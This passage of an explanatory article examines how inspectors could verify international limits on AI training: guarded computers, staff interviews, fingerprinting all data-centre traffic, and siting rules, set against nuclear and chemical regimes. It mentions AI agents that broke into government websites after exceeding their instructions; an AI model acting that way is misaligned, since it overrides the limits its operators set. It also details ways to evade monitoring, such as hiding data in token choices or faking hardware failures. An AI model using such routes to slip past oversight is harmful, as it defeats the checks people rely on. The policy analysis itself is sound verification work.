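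Fixed tests can miss a trick that nobody foresaw, but a human inspector could follow up on anything odd. The inspector would also remember what they saw and could reveal it, so one proposal is to isolate volunteers physically while they work. Baker and colleagues also consider using an AI agent, whose memory both sides could wipe afterwards. However, the agents that broke into government websites in 2026 had gone beyond their instructions, so an AI inspector would need to be confined to the room where the records are kept.

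To repeat the host's calculations exactly on the guarded computer, the inspectors may also need the same kind of chip that the host uses, which the host's own companies may have designed. American inspectors could not be sure that Chinese chips worked as claimed, and Chinese inspectors would have the same doubt about Nvidia's. The inspectors could instead have the host convert its code to run on chips they trust, then check that the results roughly agree. Imitating the host's chips in software would be safer, but about 10,000 times more expensive.

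Inspectors can question staff, who are harder for the host to manipulate than machines. Large AI models take hundreds of people to build, and OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a longer visit wouldn't expose an informer.

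At the office, the employee would read the part of the host's declaration about their own work and tell the inspectors whether it was true. The declaration would be on a laptop, and a representative of each side would watch the laptop from a position where neither could see the screen. The inspectors would therefore never read the declaration, and the host would not know which passage made the employee hesitate.

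States could start doing this soon, because it needs no new technology. It would be weakest against a government determined to cheat, which is the case that matters most. Such a government could use a small, loyal team and threaten the families of anyone who talked. As AI systems take over more of the research, the team could be even smaller.

A failed test may mean cheating, a broken meter or badly written code. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for an explanation before moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the data centre. The two sides should agree on this sequence in advance. Otherwise, a host that fails a test may suspect that the inspectors deliberately reported a failure to gain more access.

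The full system does not exist, and nobody has built a jointly guarded computer for this purpose. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the technical checks until researchers solve problems such as faked training records.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

The guarded computer can only test the jobs that the host declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would record all the data entering or leaving the building. The host could still run an undeclared job, but would struggle to get the results out.

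All network cables would pass through a gateway. For each message, the gateway calculates a fingerprint, a short code of the kind used in commitments, and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. The host stores the message. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the host has to produce the matching messages in a guarded facility and repeat the work that created them. If one message in 1,000 came from an undeclared job, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of those messages.

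The host could also hide information in how it sends a message, for instance by choosing one port number to mean "yes" and another to mean "no". The gateway therefore overwrites such details with random numbers and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Neither side can choose the random numbers, because the gateway combines a number from each side, and each side commits to its number before seeing the other's.

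Most proposals need at least one processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this need with optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light in two and have no software to corrupt. The host gets a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspectors, so it can confirm that only fingerprints leave. The inspectors can likewise watch the equipment they do not control.

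Fingerprints can still leak secrets if the messages are too short. AI services often send their answers one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. If the rest of the message were predictable, an inspector could work out the token by fingerprinting every possible message and looking for a match, as with a commitment that lacks a secret random number. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or taking one fingerprint of about 100 messages together.

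They expect the parts for a demonstration device to cost less than the engineers' time, which they estimate at a few months for a small team. Storage would cost more. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, sending tokens one by one, would produce about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the host would spend about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. That figure covers only the drives, not spare copies, electricity or the machines to hold them. But it assumes very wasteful storage, and better methods could cut the volume many times over.

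A year of stored conversations would tempt both thieves and the host's own police. Baker and colleagues discuss keeping the data for only a few days, or letting inspectors use the fingerprints to choose a small sample to keep and deleting the rest. A 1 per cent sample of the archive above would be about 13 petabytes.

The design has not been tested in hardware, and its largest gap is that a host could hide messages in the AI's answers. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, partly because chips round numbers differently, and the host could encode a message by choosing between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token even if inspectors reran the work. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the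 chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some developers have begun to do this.

Smaller gaps would remain. The host could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, which is too little to send a model but enough to send the answer to a military question. It could also signal by radio or through the power lines, so guards would have to watch the whole building.

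### Fewer sites, away from the army

States can reduce what inspectors need to see by choosing where to put AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend gathering the chips in a small number of facilities. Companies would still own their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet.

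Inspected data centres should stand well away from military bases. If inspectors must pass a radar station to reach the chips, the host has far more to hide and could use the radar as an excuse to close half the site. The data centres also need their own power lines and networks, so that meter readings do not reveal what a base is doing. An army that wants AI for its own work will resist, and states may have to exempt some military chips. The exempt chips would have to be too few to train a forbidden model on their own.

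If a country concentrates its chips in ten data centres rather than 200, inspectors have fewer sites to check, but an attacker also has fewer sites to destroy, and each is a more valuable target. A country that fears an attack more than cheating might reasonably prefer to spread its chips out.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a check that needs no access to code. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users in text requires little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could then serve customers but not train a large model together efficiently. The inspectors would have to guard the cabling, but would not need to know what any chip was computing. The host could no longer train large models at that site, so the check suits only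 data centres that it has declared for other uses.

They are concerned about a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they want checks that make cheating at least 100 times more costly, for example by making a forbidden training run take 100 times as long. They doubt that searching for secret data centres would achieve this and would rather track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, which gives compute inspectors an advantage over chemical inspectors.

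### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Compute inspections have to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes, because the host could hide copies of the trained model anywhere and no state can prove that it has deleted them all. Nuclear inspectors can watch a state dismantle a warhead, and they can detect a problem by checking for missing material, as when a plant that should hold 500 kilograms of plutonium holds 490. Copying a model removes nothing, so inspectors cannot detect hidden copies this way, and an inspector could steal a model without the host noticing.

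Inspectors have little time. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of weapons-ready plutonium within about a month. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a host could complete a run of that size between two monthly visits.

Operators can also switch chips to a new use much faster than they can convert a factory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host must start recording the vehicles that leave a challenged site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and can take up to 108 hours to let them in. A plant that made nerve agent may still have traces in its pipes by then. A data centre could stop a forbidden run, save the model and return to answering customers in an afternoon, without any vehicle leaving the site. Inspectors on a surprise visit would find the chips but not learn what they had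 been used for. They would need continuous metering or fingerprinting, which is more intrusive than anything most chemical plants accept.

Ordinary work is also more sensitive in a data centre than in a chemical plant. An inspector can test a chemical plant for nerve agent without learning its customers' secrets. In a commercial data centre, a test for forbidden training has to run alongside customers' work, and the same chips may process medical records one minute and a bank's trading plans the next.

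These differences make the nuclear and chemical systems a better guide to procedure than to technology. Data centre inspections could borrow their random selection, escorts, sealed equipment and short answers, but not the computer that produces the answers. Neither side should rely on that computer before trying to break it. The United States and China could propose a trial in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026, although the dialogue does not by itself commit either country to inspections. They could start with a single rack of older chips and a harmless model, with each side in turn trying to cheat while the other tries to steal the model.
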